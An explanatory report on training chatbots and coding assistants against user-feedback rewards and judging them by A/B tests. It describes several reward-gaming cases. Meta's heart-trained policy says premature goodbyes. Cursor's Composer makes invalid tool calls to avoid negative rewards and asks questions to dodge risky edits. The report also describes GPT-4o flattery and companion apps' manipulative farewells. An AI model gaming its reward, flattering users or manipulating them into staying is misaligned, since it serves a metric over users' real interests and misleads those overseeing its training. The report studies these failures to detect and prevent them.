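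1. Engineers take a prompt from user traffic, consisting of the character's description and the conversation so far.
2. The policy writes several replies to it.
3. The reward model scores each reply.
4. The algorithm makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
5. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same policy.

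The fourth step uses the advantage, which is a reply's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so GRPO works even if scores are not comparable between prompts. In simplified notation, training maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

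A is the advantage, and ρ is the reply's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update. The clip function removes any benefit from moving ρ more than ε away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which limits how much one batch can change the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's.

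The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training perfectly maximised the average score minus the penalty, each reply's probability would be proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(score/β). Suppose 1% of the reference model's replies to a prompt are goodbyes, and a goodbye scores one point more than any other reply. Goodbyes would rise to 7% of replies with β = 0.5, and to 60% with β = 0.2. The penalty restrains the policy equally whether goodbyes are a real improvement or the reward model scores them too highly by mistake.

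Nie and colleagues use a moving average of earlier checkpoints as the reference, so the reference follows the policy. Their penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move. They also keep the conversation fixed and train the policy only on the final reply, so the policy gets credit for what happens five turns later only if the reward model has learned to predict it.

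If all replies to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Nie and colleagues therefore favour prompts whose replies vary widely in score. They had earlier used online DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Switching to GRPO raised engagement breadth by 1.52% in a live test, probably because GRPO uses the scores of all the replies.

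### Selecting examples or rewarding the policy

Before reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues fine-tune the policy on replies that their reward models scored highly. The candidates include replies from 405-billion-parameter models, so the policy can also learn from models larger than the 70-billion-parameter ones Meta deploys. The team rebuilds this training set from recent traffic for every new version.

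This is the only stage of training that uses user-signal scores, which the policy could exploit in reinforcement learning.

*PushGen* (2025), which describes a system for writing push notifications about videos, reports a similar decision. People click much more often on notifications that name a celebrity or give a specific number. Training the system directly against a reward model of clicks can increase its use of these details until the notifications contain invented facts. The researchers therefore use the reward model only to choose between finished notifications and have postponed reinforcement learning.

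Selection becomes a form of reinforcement learning when engineers repeat it on the policy's latest replies. Han and colleagues trained the Meta AI chatbot this way. They sampled four replies to each prompt from the policy and trained it on the best one, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each.

Repeated rounds of selection and training can make a small bias large. Suppose 0.72% of replies contain "bye" and the reward model always scores those replies highest. If we keep the best-scoring of every four replies, 2.8% of the kept replies will contain "bye". If the policy then learns to say "bye" at that rate, the share rises to 11% in the next round and 37% in the one after that.

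### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of P[Love], and compared them on live users.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
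| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both increases in hearts were statistically significant, but they were smaller than the 18% and 33% increases in the average P[Love] score. Such a gap is common when a policy is trained against a score. However, the percentages are only roughly comparable because the P[Love] averages are not corrected for the extra hearts in the training data.

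Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are misleading because the helpfulness model was trained on pairs, so its scores have no natural zero. The score differences are easier to interpret when converted to probabilities with the logistic function. For a difference of 0.07, the helpfulness model gives the original policy's reply about a 52% chance of being preferred, and for 0.25, about 56%. The larger weight therefore reduced helpfulness moderately, and the smaller one hardly at all.

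The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. Their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. OpenAI had a related problem with flattery in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The policy trained with a weight of 0.3 also said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot answered each message with a farewell. In another reply that P[Love] scored highly, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

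The exploit came from the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Training rewarded goodbyes as if they caused hearts, although saying goodbye earlier does not make a conversation satisfying.

But goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" still received hearts at twice the normal rate of 0.1%, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must then have come from something else, perhaps the warmer tone. Meta would therefore lose few hearts by removing the goodbyes, but it would still not know whether the rest of the increase reflects better conversations.

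Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes with the smaller weight and considered that policy a healthy balance. But its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled and its follow-up questions had halved, so the smaller weight had weakened the exploit but not removed it. They did not publish retention results for the three policies, which would have helped show whether ending conversations early drove people away.

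### The win rate of version 12

A policy can also exploit a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, as the failure of version 12 of Meta's characters showed. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic, which comes from people Meta asks to test the characters. Nie and colleagues took the gap as evidence that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations used to train the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, below their 65% limit.

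Their own results give the limit little support.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
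| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% and produced the two largest gains in breadth. A company that strictly applied the limit would have rejected them. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 exceeded it on this measure.

The gap between the two win rates identifies the failure better. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. A real improvement should usually appear in both sets of conversations, while an exploit may work only on prompts similar to those in the reward model's training data. But Meta has only one failure to learn from, so it cannot know how large a gap is safe.

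### Constraints and ensembles

Changing how the rewards combine can make exploits harder. Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only if helpfulness is high, which should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in reply to gibberish.

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), by ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, uses a softer version of this idea. The system chooses and orders the products, videos, livestreams and advertisements that a shopper sees. Its reward is a weighted geometric mean of scores for clicks, orders, sales and repeat purchases. Suppose one option scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two equally weighted goals and another scores 0.5 on both. Both average 0.5, but their geometric means are 0.3 and 0.5, so the balanced option gets the higher reward.

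The researchers also compared two ways of enforcing rules about the mix of content. When they added the rules to the reward as a separate term, 3.1% of results broke the rule on content types and 2.0% broke the rule on spacing out categories. When they instead blocked or penalised items that broke the rules while the system was choosing what to show, the rates fell to 0.1% and 0.3%. Estimated sales were slightly lower with the second method, but the difference was smaller than the daily variation.

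Chatbots are harder to constrain this way. A program can count videos in a list, but deciding whether a goodbye is premature requires another model, which makes its own mistakes. Blocking the word "bye" would prevent proper farewells and still miss premature ones that use other words, such as "take care".

Another remedy is to use several reward models. Selecting the highest-scoring reply favours replies whose scores are too high by chance. If four replies are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the selected reply's score will be about 1.03 too high on average. Averaging the scores from three models with independent errors reduces this to about 0.59.

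*OneTrans-GSR* reports a live test of this remedy. The team trained one policy against a single reward model and another against three, each trained from different starting values on a different part of the data. The second policy's reward was the three models' average score minus a small penalty for disagreement between them.

| Reward | Estimated gain in sales, offline | Gain in sales per user, live |
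|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 33.7% | 1.41% |
| Three reward models | 28.7% | 2.63% |

A team that chose by the offline estimate would have released the worse policy. That estimate is a reward-model score, so a policy that exploits errors in the scores can look better than it is. However, the two columns measure different things. The researchers report that each policy beat the old system, but they did not test whether the two policies differed significantly from each other. They also changed the averaging, the data and the penalty together. The penalty was only 0.01 times the standard deviation of the three scores, so averaging probably mattered more than the penalty.

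Averaging reward models does not correct errors that they all share. Three models trained on Meta AI's logs would all learn that goodbyes attract hearts, so their scores would still agree while the policy exploited this pattern. Meta would need a reward model based on different evidence, such as annotators' judgements of whether the conversation had really ended.

### Recent conversations and shorter cycles

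A policy can also perform worse because its training prompts are out of date. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a live test, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth than the other. The gain in breadth was about the same as the gain from switching to GRPO.

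This is probably because each prompt includes the chatbot's own earlier replies. Old prompts train the policy to continue conversations the current version would no longer have, and can pass on old habits of style. The topics and users may also have changed between versions, and the test does not separate these explanations.

Cursor has gone further by making the whole cycle short. Its coding assistant is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports. The company first used the approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a reward that comes straight from the user's action. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

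0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but the policy did become more selective. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

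The method needs recent data because the basic update formula is valid only for actions taken by the policy being trained. After each update, Cursor has to deploy the new policy and collect new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. The team collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and deploys it. The process takes about five hours. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error.

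Even with such recent data, Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the team at first discarded examples with invalid calls. A failed task received a negative reward, while an invalid call received none, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Any filter that removes rows from a log can create the same incentive, because a model can avoid a negative reward by producing output that the filter removes.

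In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, so asking a question could avoid a penalty. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. Meta's heart-trained policies, by contrast, asked too few questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was useful at that point in the conversation.

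Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to hide in live use than in a simulation because real users complain when their work isn't done. That is convincing for code that fails to run, but less so for a cheerful farewell or a flattering answer, which users may reward. A short update cycle can also spread an exploit to users sooner if the team doesn't test for it.

Short cycles also restrict which signals a company can use. Composer usually gets a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a five-hour cycle leaves enough time to collect it. At that pace, a label for activity on day seven would arrive too late, after more than thirty new versions.

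## Testing the new policy on live users

A policy that scores well with the reward model may still disappoint users, so companies test it on some of them before releasing it to everyone. Switching all users at once and comparing the months before and after is less reliable, because much else changes over time. *Sports Agent* (2026), on a chatbot for analysing sports data, compares 30 days under an old system in July 2026 with 30 days under a new one in October. Day-seven retention was 2.39 times as high in October. The new system may explain part of the increase, but interest in sport also varies with the season, and the two months probably attracted different users.

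An A/B test avoids this problem by running both policies at once and assigning users to them at random. Drawing on their work at Microsoft, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Novelty and Primacy* that seasons, competitors and other product launches then affect both groups alike. Any difference beyond chance must come from the new policy.

The test estimates the policy's average effect only on people who use the app while the test runs, a limitation noted in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019). A daily user is certain to appear in a one-week test, but someone who opens the app on one random day a month has less than a one in four chance of appearing. The result therefore describes frequent users better than occasional ones.

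### Breadth and depth at Meta

Nie and colleagues test every new version of Meta's characters, and any promising change to the training recipe, for seven days. They usually give the new policy to 10% of traffic and compare it with another 10% that keeps the current one. They report two metrics:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days the user engaged / days in the test)

depth = total engagement in the group / number of users who engaged at all

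Suppose four users engage on 7, 5, 2 and 0 days of a week and send 70, 20, 6 and 0 messages. Breadth is (7 + 5 + 2 + 0)/(7 × 4) = 0.5. If engagement is measured in messages, depth is 96/3 = 32.

The lift depends on the test group's average divided by the control group's. Both averages are uncertain, so their ratio needs a special confidence interval. Nie and colleagues use Fieller's method, which keeps every ratio r that satisfies:

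(test − r · control)² / (σ_T² + r² · σ_C²) ≤ 1.96²

The σ's are the standard errors of the two averages. The interval can be longer on one side than the other. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, found in simulations that a simpler method was about as accurate with 200 or more users per group, so the choice of method hardly matters at Meta's scale.

Depth has a more serious weakness because it counts only users who engaged, and the policy can influence who does, even though random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start. Suppose that in a control group of 1,000 people, 400 heavy users send 24 messages each, 100 light users send 4 each, and the rest send none. Depth is 20 messages per engaged user. If a new policy drives away the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises 20% to 24, although the group sends 4% fewer messages.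 If the policy instead attracts another 100 light users, depth falls by 13%, although the group sends more messages.

Dividing by the number of users in the group, including those who sent nothing, solves the problem. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) points out that most engagement metrics allow this, because an absent user's engagement is zero. Meta's breadth metric already counts absent users, so it would probably have fallen if a new version had driven many people away. Analysts can also check whether the number of engaged users differs between the groups by more than chance would explain.

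### The record of eight versions

In Nie and colleagues' detailed results, six of the eight versions tested after the public launch raised both breadth and depth. Nie and colleagues report seven, but breadth fell with version 8 and depth with version 12, so seven is the number of tests in which each metric rose. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had statistically significant gains on both metrics.

*On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) explains that picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. The bias is probably small here. Version 14 had the largest lift in breadth, at 8.8%, and its whole interval (6.5% to 11.2%) is well above the next-best version's estimate of 4.5%. Version 13's lead over version 11 in depth (19.4% against 18.2%) could be luck, but choosing the higher of two such results would overstate the effect by less than a percentage point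 on average.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from better replies. Version 9 let users request images, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with a 1.7% lift in breadth, which is version 9's entire gain. In version 10, the chatbot began adding images unprompted, which they call the main reason for that version's 2.1% lift. An A/B test measures the combined effect of every difference between the two groups, so Meta would have to test two policies with the same features to isolate the effect of training against the reward model.

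### Counting hearts

Han and colleagues tested their heart-trained policies on at least a million prompts per group. Users sent hearts for 0.1% of the original policy's replies and 0.1097% of those from the policy with the smaller heart weight. With exactly a million prompts each, that is 1,000 hearts against 1,097. The standard test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p_T − p_C) / √(2p(1 − p)/N)

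Here p_T and p_C are the two rates, p is their average and N is the number of prompts per group. The difference is 0.000097 and the standard error 0.0000458, so z is 2.12. If the policies were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3.4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit.

The formula treats every prompt as independent, but Han and colleagues randomised users, and one user's prompts are not independent. Some people send hearts often, while most never do. If every user sends m prompts and the correlation between two prompts from the same user is ρ, Deng and colleagues' formula multiplies the variance by:

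1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 11 prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1.5 times as large. Then z falls to 2.12/√1.5 = 1.73, and the probability of such a result by chance rises to about 8%. Han and colleagues report neither the number of prompts per user nor the correlation, but a variance just 1.17 times as large would make the result insignificant. The 28% lift from the larger weight has a z of 5.9, so it would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large.

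Ignoring correlation within users also makes planned tests too short. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) describes an experiment that would have lasted one week under the standard formula but needed four once the calculation allowed for this correlation.

A company also has to decide whether to average over replies, which gives each reply equal weight, or over users, which gives each person equal weight. Suppose there are equal numbers of heavy users, who receive 90 replies each, and light users, who receive 10, and everyone sends hearts for 2% of replies. A new policy lowers the rate to 1% among heavy users and raises it to 4% among light ones. Averaged over replies, the rate falls to 1.3%, but averaged over users, it rises to 2.5%. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) warns that the two averages can lead to opposite conclusions.

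### How much traffic a small improvement needs

For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ between two rates, Zhou and colleagues give the standard number of observations per group as:

n = 2p(1 − p) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

A 5% lift in hearts raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.105%, so δ is 0.00005 and n is about 6.4 million prompts. The table compares this with other cases, assuming that 15% of new users are normally active on day seven.

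| Change to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% lift in hearts | 1.6 million prompts |
| 5% lift in hearts | 6.4 million prompts |
| 5% lift in hearts, with 1.5 times the variance | 9.6 million prompts |
| 5% lift in D7 retention | 36,000 new users |
| 2.3% lift in D7 retention | 170,000 new users |

Halving the lift a test must detect roughly quadruples the traffic it needs. At 10% of traffic per group, a one-week test for a 5% lift in hearts needs an app with about 9 million prompts a day, or 14 million with the larger variance. Retention needs far fewer observations because it is much more common than a heart, but each observation is a new user the company must follow for a week. The last row matches the gain that Kaon AI reports from training on pairs from the same session.

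### What a week can miss

An effect in the first week may not last. Sadeghi and colleagues distinguish the novelty effect, in which interest in a change wears off, from the primacy effect, in which engagement grows as people get used to it. In one of their examples, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. People had apparently kept clicking because they expected the old website, and Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them.

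Meta's images could have had a novelty effect too, since people may try a new feature for a few days and then forget it. A change of tone could have the opposite problem if regular users dislike it at first. In both cases, the difference between the groups changes over time. A decline in use across all groups is not enough to show a novelty effect, because it cancels out when analysts compare the groups. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) found this kind of decline in a seven-week trial of nutrition chatbots, where engagement fell in every group.

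Longer experiments have sometimes changed the conclusion:

- Facebook tested sending fewer notifications, and use of the site fell at first. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), it then recovered slowly, and after a year people with fewer notifications used Facebook more than the others.
- The music service Pandora varied the number of audio advertisements for 21 months. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, report that listening was three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month test would have suggested.
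- Google found that people gradually learn to ignore advertisements if the ones they see are poor. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, write that such studies, which usually lasted about three months, led Google to show about 50% fewer advertisements on phones.

But early gains can also last. *WeSearch* (2026), on a new search system for the Chinese app WeChat, followed a one-week test with a one-month test. In the longer test, the click rate was still 0.68% higher, and users opened 2.27% more articles. WeSearch improved the search results, while the three earlier examples concern interruptions, which people tolerate for a while. By analogy, a chatbot may keep its gains if it gives better answers but lose them if it holds users with cliffhangers or constant questions, and a one-week rise in messages would look the same in both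 cases.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, but they show how a harmful conversation can count as engagement. Suppose users send 20 messages on average, and a new policy draws one user in a thousand into a spiral, raising that person's messages from 20 to 200. The average rises by 0.9%, so the harm would appear in an A/B test as a small improvement.

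Finally, a live test can miss outcomes that the company does not measure. Time spent in an app is a poor measure of its value to the user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared Facebook users who saw advertisements with users who saw almost none. The first group spent 9.4% less time on the site, but the typical user in each group wanted about the same payment to give it up for a month ($31.04 and $31.95, a difference that was not statistically significant). Asking users about their satisfaction is more direct, but *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) warns that a new version can influence who answers the survey. If dissatisfied users leave before they see the survey, the average rating rises. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering also did well in live tests before its release.

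### Holdout groups

A company can measure effects over months by withholding its changes from a small random group of users. Facebook has had such a holdout group for advertisements since 2013. At the time of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the group contained 0.5% of users. Facebook had assigned them to it when they signed up and had shown them almost no advertisements since.

A chatbot company could similarly keep a group on an old policy while everyone else receives each new version. This would be a good check on Meta's record. If all the one-week lifts had lasted and built on one another, the eight versions would together have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. Nie and colleagues show strong cumulative growth in engagement but acknowledge that new models did not cause all of it. A comparison with users still on version 7 would separate the models' contribution from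 growth that would have happened anyway. But Meta would have to keep an old model running, and the users on it would miss later improvements, including safety fixes unless engineers added them separately.

Hohnhold and colleagues use another design to test whether a change has altered users' habits. After months of testing, they give the treatment and control groups the same system, so any remaining difference between the groups must come from what users experienced earlier. To measure this effect without waiting until the end, they also give the new system to a different random set of users each day and compare them with users who have had it all along.

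For a chatbot, this comparison would work only in new conversations, because in an existing one the new policy would partly imitate the previous policy's replies.

### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is one that a new policy must not make worse, even if it improves the main metric. Kaon AI's main metrics are retention and the rate at which users return. It also monitors padding in replies, complaints and sudden increases in regeneration. It immediately rolls back any policy that lengthens conversations while fewer users return. This is a useful safeguard because a policy can lengthen conversations by wasting users' time, and users who feel their time was wasted are less likely to return.

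Kaon can check one half of the rule, longer sessions, as soon as a session ends, but needs a week to check the other half, D7 retention. An immediate rollback therefore has to rely on whether users return sooner, such as the next day, and could miss a policy that people enjoy for three days and then abandon.

Kaon also does not specify how large a fall in the return rate should count against a policy. If a policy has no effect on returns, the measured rate will still fall about half the time by chance, so reacting to every fall would mean rejecting many harmless policies. Waiting for a statistically significant fall would let some harmful policies through. With 36,000 new users per group and a normal D7 retention of 15%, the margin of error is about 3.5% of the normal rate, so a real relative loss of 2% would usually go unnoticed.

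A stricter rule would be to release a policy only if the confidence interval excludes a loss larger than the company will accept. If that limit is 2%, the test would need about 220,000 new users per group to give a policy with no effect on retention an 80% chance of passing.

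## Why user signals change meaning when the policy changes

Kaon AI keeps recalibrating its reward model because the same user signal may mean something different under a new policy. The company gives no measurements of such changes, but simple arithmetic shows how they can happen.

### Three problems that look alike

When a new policy earns high scores but disappoints users, the reward model may have any of three problems.

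The policy may write kinds of replies that were not in the reward model's training data. For example, a role-play app might start ending scenes with a choice of three actions, and the reward model would have to score these endings without data on whether people like them. The new logs contain people's reactions to these endings, so retraining on the logs adds the missing data.

The reward model may also have had an error from the start that did little harm until the policy learned to exploit it. For example, Meta's policies trained to earn heart reactions said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. New logs would probably contain many premature goodbyes that received no heart, so retraining on them could correct this error too.

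Signal drift is a change in how much a user's action reveals about their satisfaction. It can occur while the reward model still predicts the action perfectly. Comparing the model's predictions with the logs won't expose the drift, and retraining on new logs won't correct it, because the labels still record only the action.

An experiment without signal drift shows how much retraining can reduce the other two problems. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large reward model with fixed parameters as a simulated annotator. In each of four rounds, they used it to label replies from the latest policy, trained a much smaller reward model on those labels, and trained a policy against the smaller model. In the first round, the policies that moved furthest from the original model scored very poorly with the simulated annotator. By the fourth round,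 policies that moved just as far scored well if training had restarted from the original model each time. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained.

Training on the verdicts from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Using all rounds depends on the annotator's standards staying the same. If a label means something different in each round, the reward model learns an outdated relationship from the old data.

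### More continuation without more satisfaction

In this example, an app treats continuing the conversation as a sign of satisfaction. Its new policy ends each reply with a teaser, such as a hint that a character is hiding something. The numbers are invented.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfied users who continue | 50% | 70% |
| Dissatisfied users who continue | 20% | 60% |
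| All users who continue | 38% | 66% |
| Satisfied share of those who continue | 79% | 64% |
| Satisfied share of those who leave | 48% | 53% |

Under the old policy, the continuation rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, and 0.30/0.38, or 79%, of the people who continue are satisfied. Under the new policy, many more people continue, but only 64% of them are satisfied. Satisfied users are now only 1.17 times as likely to continue as dissatisfied ones, down from 2.5 times, so continuation is much weaker evidence of satisfaction.

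If the company keeps using the old shares to interpret its logs, it will estimate that about 69% of users are satisfied and report a nine-point gain that never happened. An analyst could notice this mistake. At the old rates, only half of users would continue even if everyone were satisfied, so a continuation rate of 66% means that the relationship between satisfaction and continuation has changed. A milder teaser that raised continuation to 45% would be harder to catch, because the result would look exactly like a rise in satisfaction to 83%.

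A reward model retrained on the new logs would correctly predict that 66% of users continue after a reply with a teaser. Its probabilities would be well calibrated, and the next policy update would favour even more teasers.

The users in this example may have always responded to teasers this way, but the old policy seldom wrote any. In that case, if the company knew how satisfied some of these users were, it could correct for teasers separately, just as it might correct for the different copy rates of emails and trivia answers. If users do change, they react differently to the same reply, so even examples that were once reliable can mislead.

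### Causes of signal drift

Some replies trigger the logged action directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps after short conversations in which GPT-4o played the user. The chatbots answered 37% of the farewells with a manipulative tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

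The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. A label for continuing within ten minutes would count an angry answer as a success. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so the same reply could raise the label for continuing and lower the one for returning. The study does not show that the companies' chatbots learned these tactics from user signals.

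Users also adapt to a chatbot or tire of it. Kaon AI calls the second effect novelty decay, where the same kind of stimulation wears out. After a dozen teasers that lead nowhere, a user may stop answering them and also ignore the chatbot's sincere questions. The log would then show a poor reaction to a good question because the user had learned from earlier replies not to answer.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which online workers described abstract shapes and a model had to select the right ones. Early in the experiment, the workers adapted by using shorter messages and a smaller vocabulary. A reward model that treated short messages as a sign of boredom would have been wrong about these workers, who had simply become more efficient.

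When users leave, the log records only the reactions of those who stay. Suppose half of an app's 1,000 users love a new style and 90% of them are satisfied, while the other half dislike it and 30% are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 60%. If half of the second group leaves, satisfaction among the remaining 750 users is 70%, although nobody has become happier. The people who love the style now make up two thirds of the users, so they have more influence on the next reward model. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar selection effect, in which some users leave and those who remain continue to shape the system, but the paper is conceptual and has no data.

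Changes to the interface can also change what a signal means. If users of Meta AI could send a heart with one tap instead of pressing and holding a message, they would probably send more hearts, many of them for replies they liked only a little. Companies often release new features together with a new policy, as Meta did with image generation, so the logs mix the two effects.

Finally, better answers can make further messages unnecessary. In Chen and colleagues' game, the share of successful rounds rose from 31% to 82% as the model learned, while the average number of turns fell from 8.9 to 6.7. A reward for longer conversations would have favoured the worse model. But requests to start again also became rarer, so complaints remained a useful signal in the game.

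### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of models that influence their own data. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction affects the predicted outcome. For instance, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce when the model is in use. For a chatbot, θ could be the reward model and D(θ) the logs that the company collects after training a policy against it and releasing that policy. Retraining then follows the rule:

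next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under these conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. Plotted against the parameters, it forms a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere, so there is one best model for any set of data.
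- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most L times any change in the parameters or the data.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. Moving the parameters by one unit changes the distribution of the data by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to move the data points on average to turn one distribution into the other.
- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/L.

Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εL/γ. If this factor is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

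In one of the paper's examples, retraining never settles. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and people respond with a 1 if the prediction is below one half and a 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A chatbot could get into a similar cycle if users responded to teasers only when they were rare. The policy would learn to use teasers constantly, users would start to ignore them, the next policy would drop them, and they would become effective again.

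Even a stable model need not be optimal. In a simplified version of another of the paper's examples, the model predicts the probability f that a coin lands heads, and the true probability depends on the prediction:

true probability = 0.7 + 0.2 · (f − 0.5)

The stable prediction is 0.75, because the true probability is then also 0.75. Its average squared error is 0.1875. A prediction of 0.83 is too high, since it makes the true probability 0.77, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more likely to land heads and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close when the model has little influence on the data.

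Even the optimal model may be the wrong goal for a company that wants satisfied users. A reward model can achieve a low loss because the policy has made users' behaviour more predictable, for example by provoking almost everyone into replying.

### Whether the theory applies to chatbots

It is doubtful that the theorem's conditions hold for language models. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, because many parameter settings produce the same outputs. Engineers could avoid this problem by training only a final linear layer and penalising large weights, but the other conditions would still have to hold.

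Small changes to the reward model may also change the data a lot, because policy training amplifies small differences in score. In the earlier example, one extra point raised goodbyes from 1% to 60% of replies when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak. A stronger penalty reduces this sensitivity.

The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when a company releases it. This is false if users learn, tire or leave. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) relaxes the assumption by letting people's current behaviour depend on their earlier behaviour as well as on the current policy. A survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes other extensions, including one in which inaccurate predictions make users lose trust in the model. These extensions still need limits on how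 strongly the data respond to the model.

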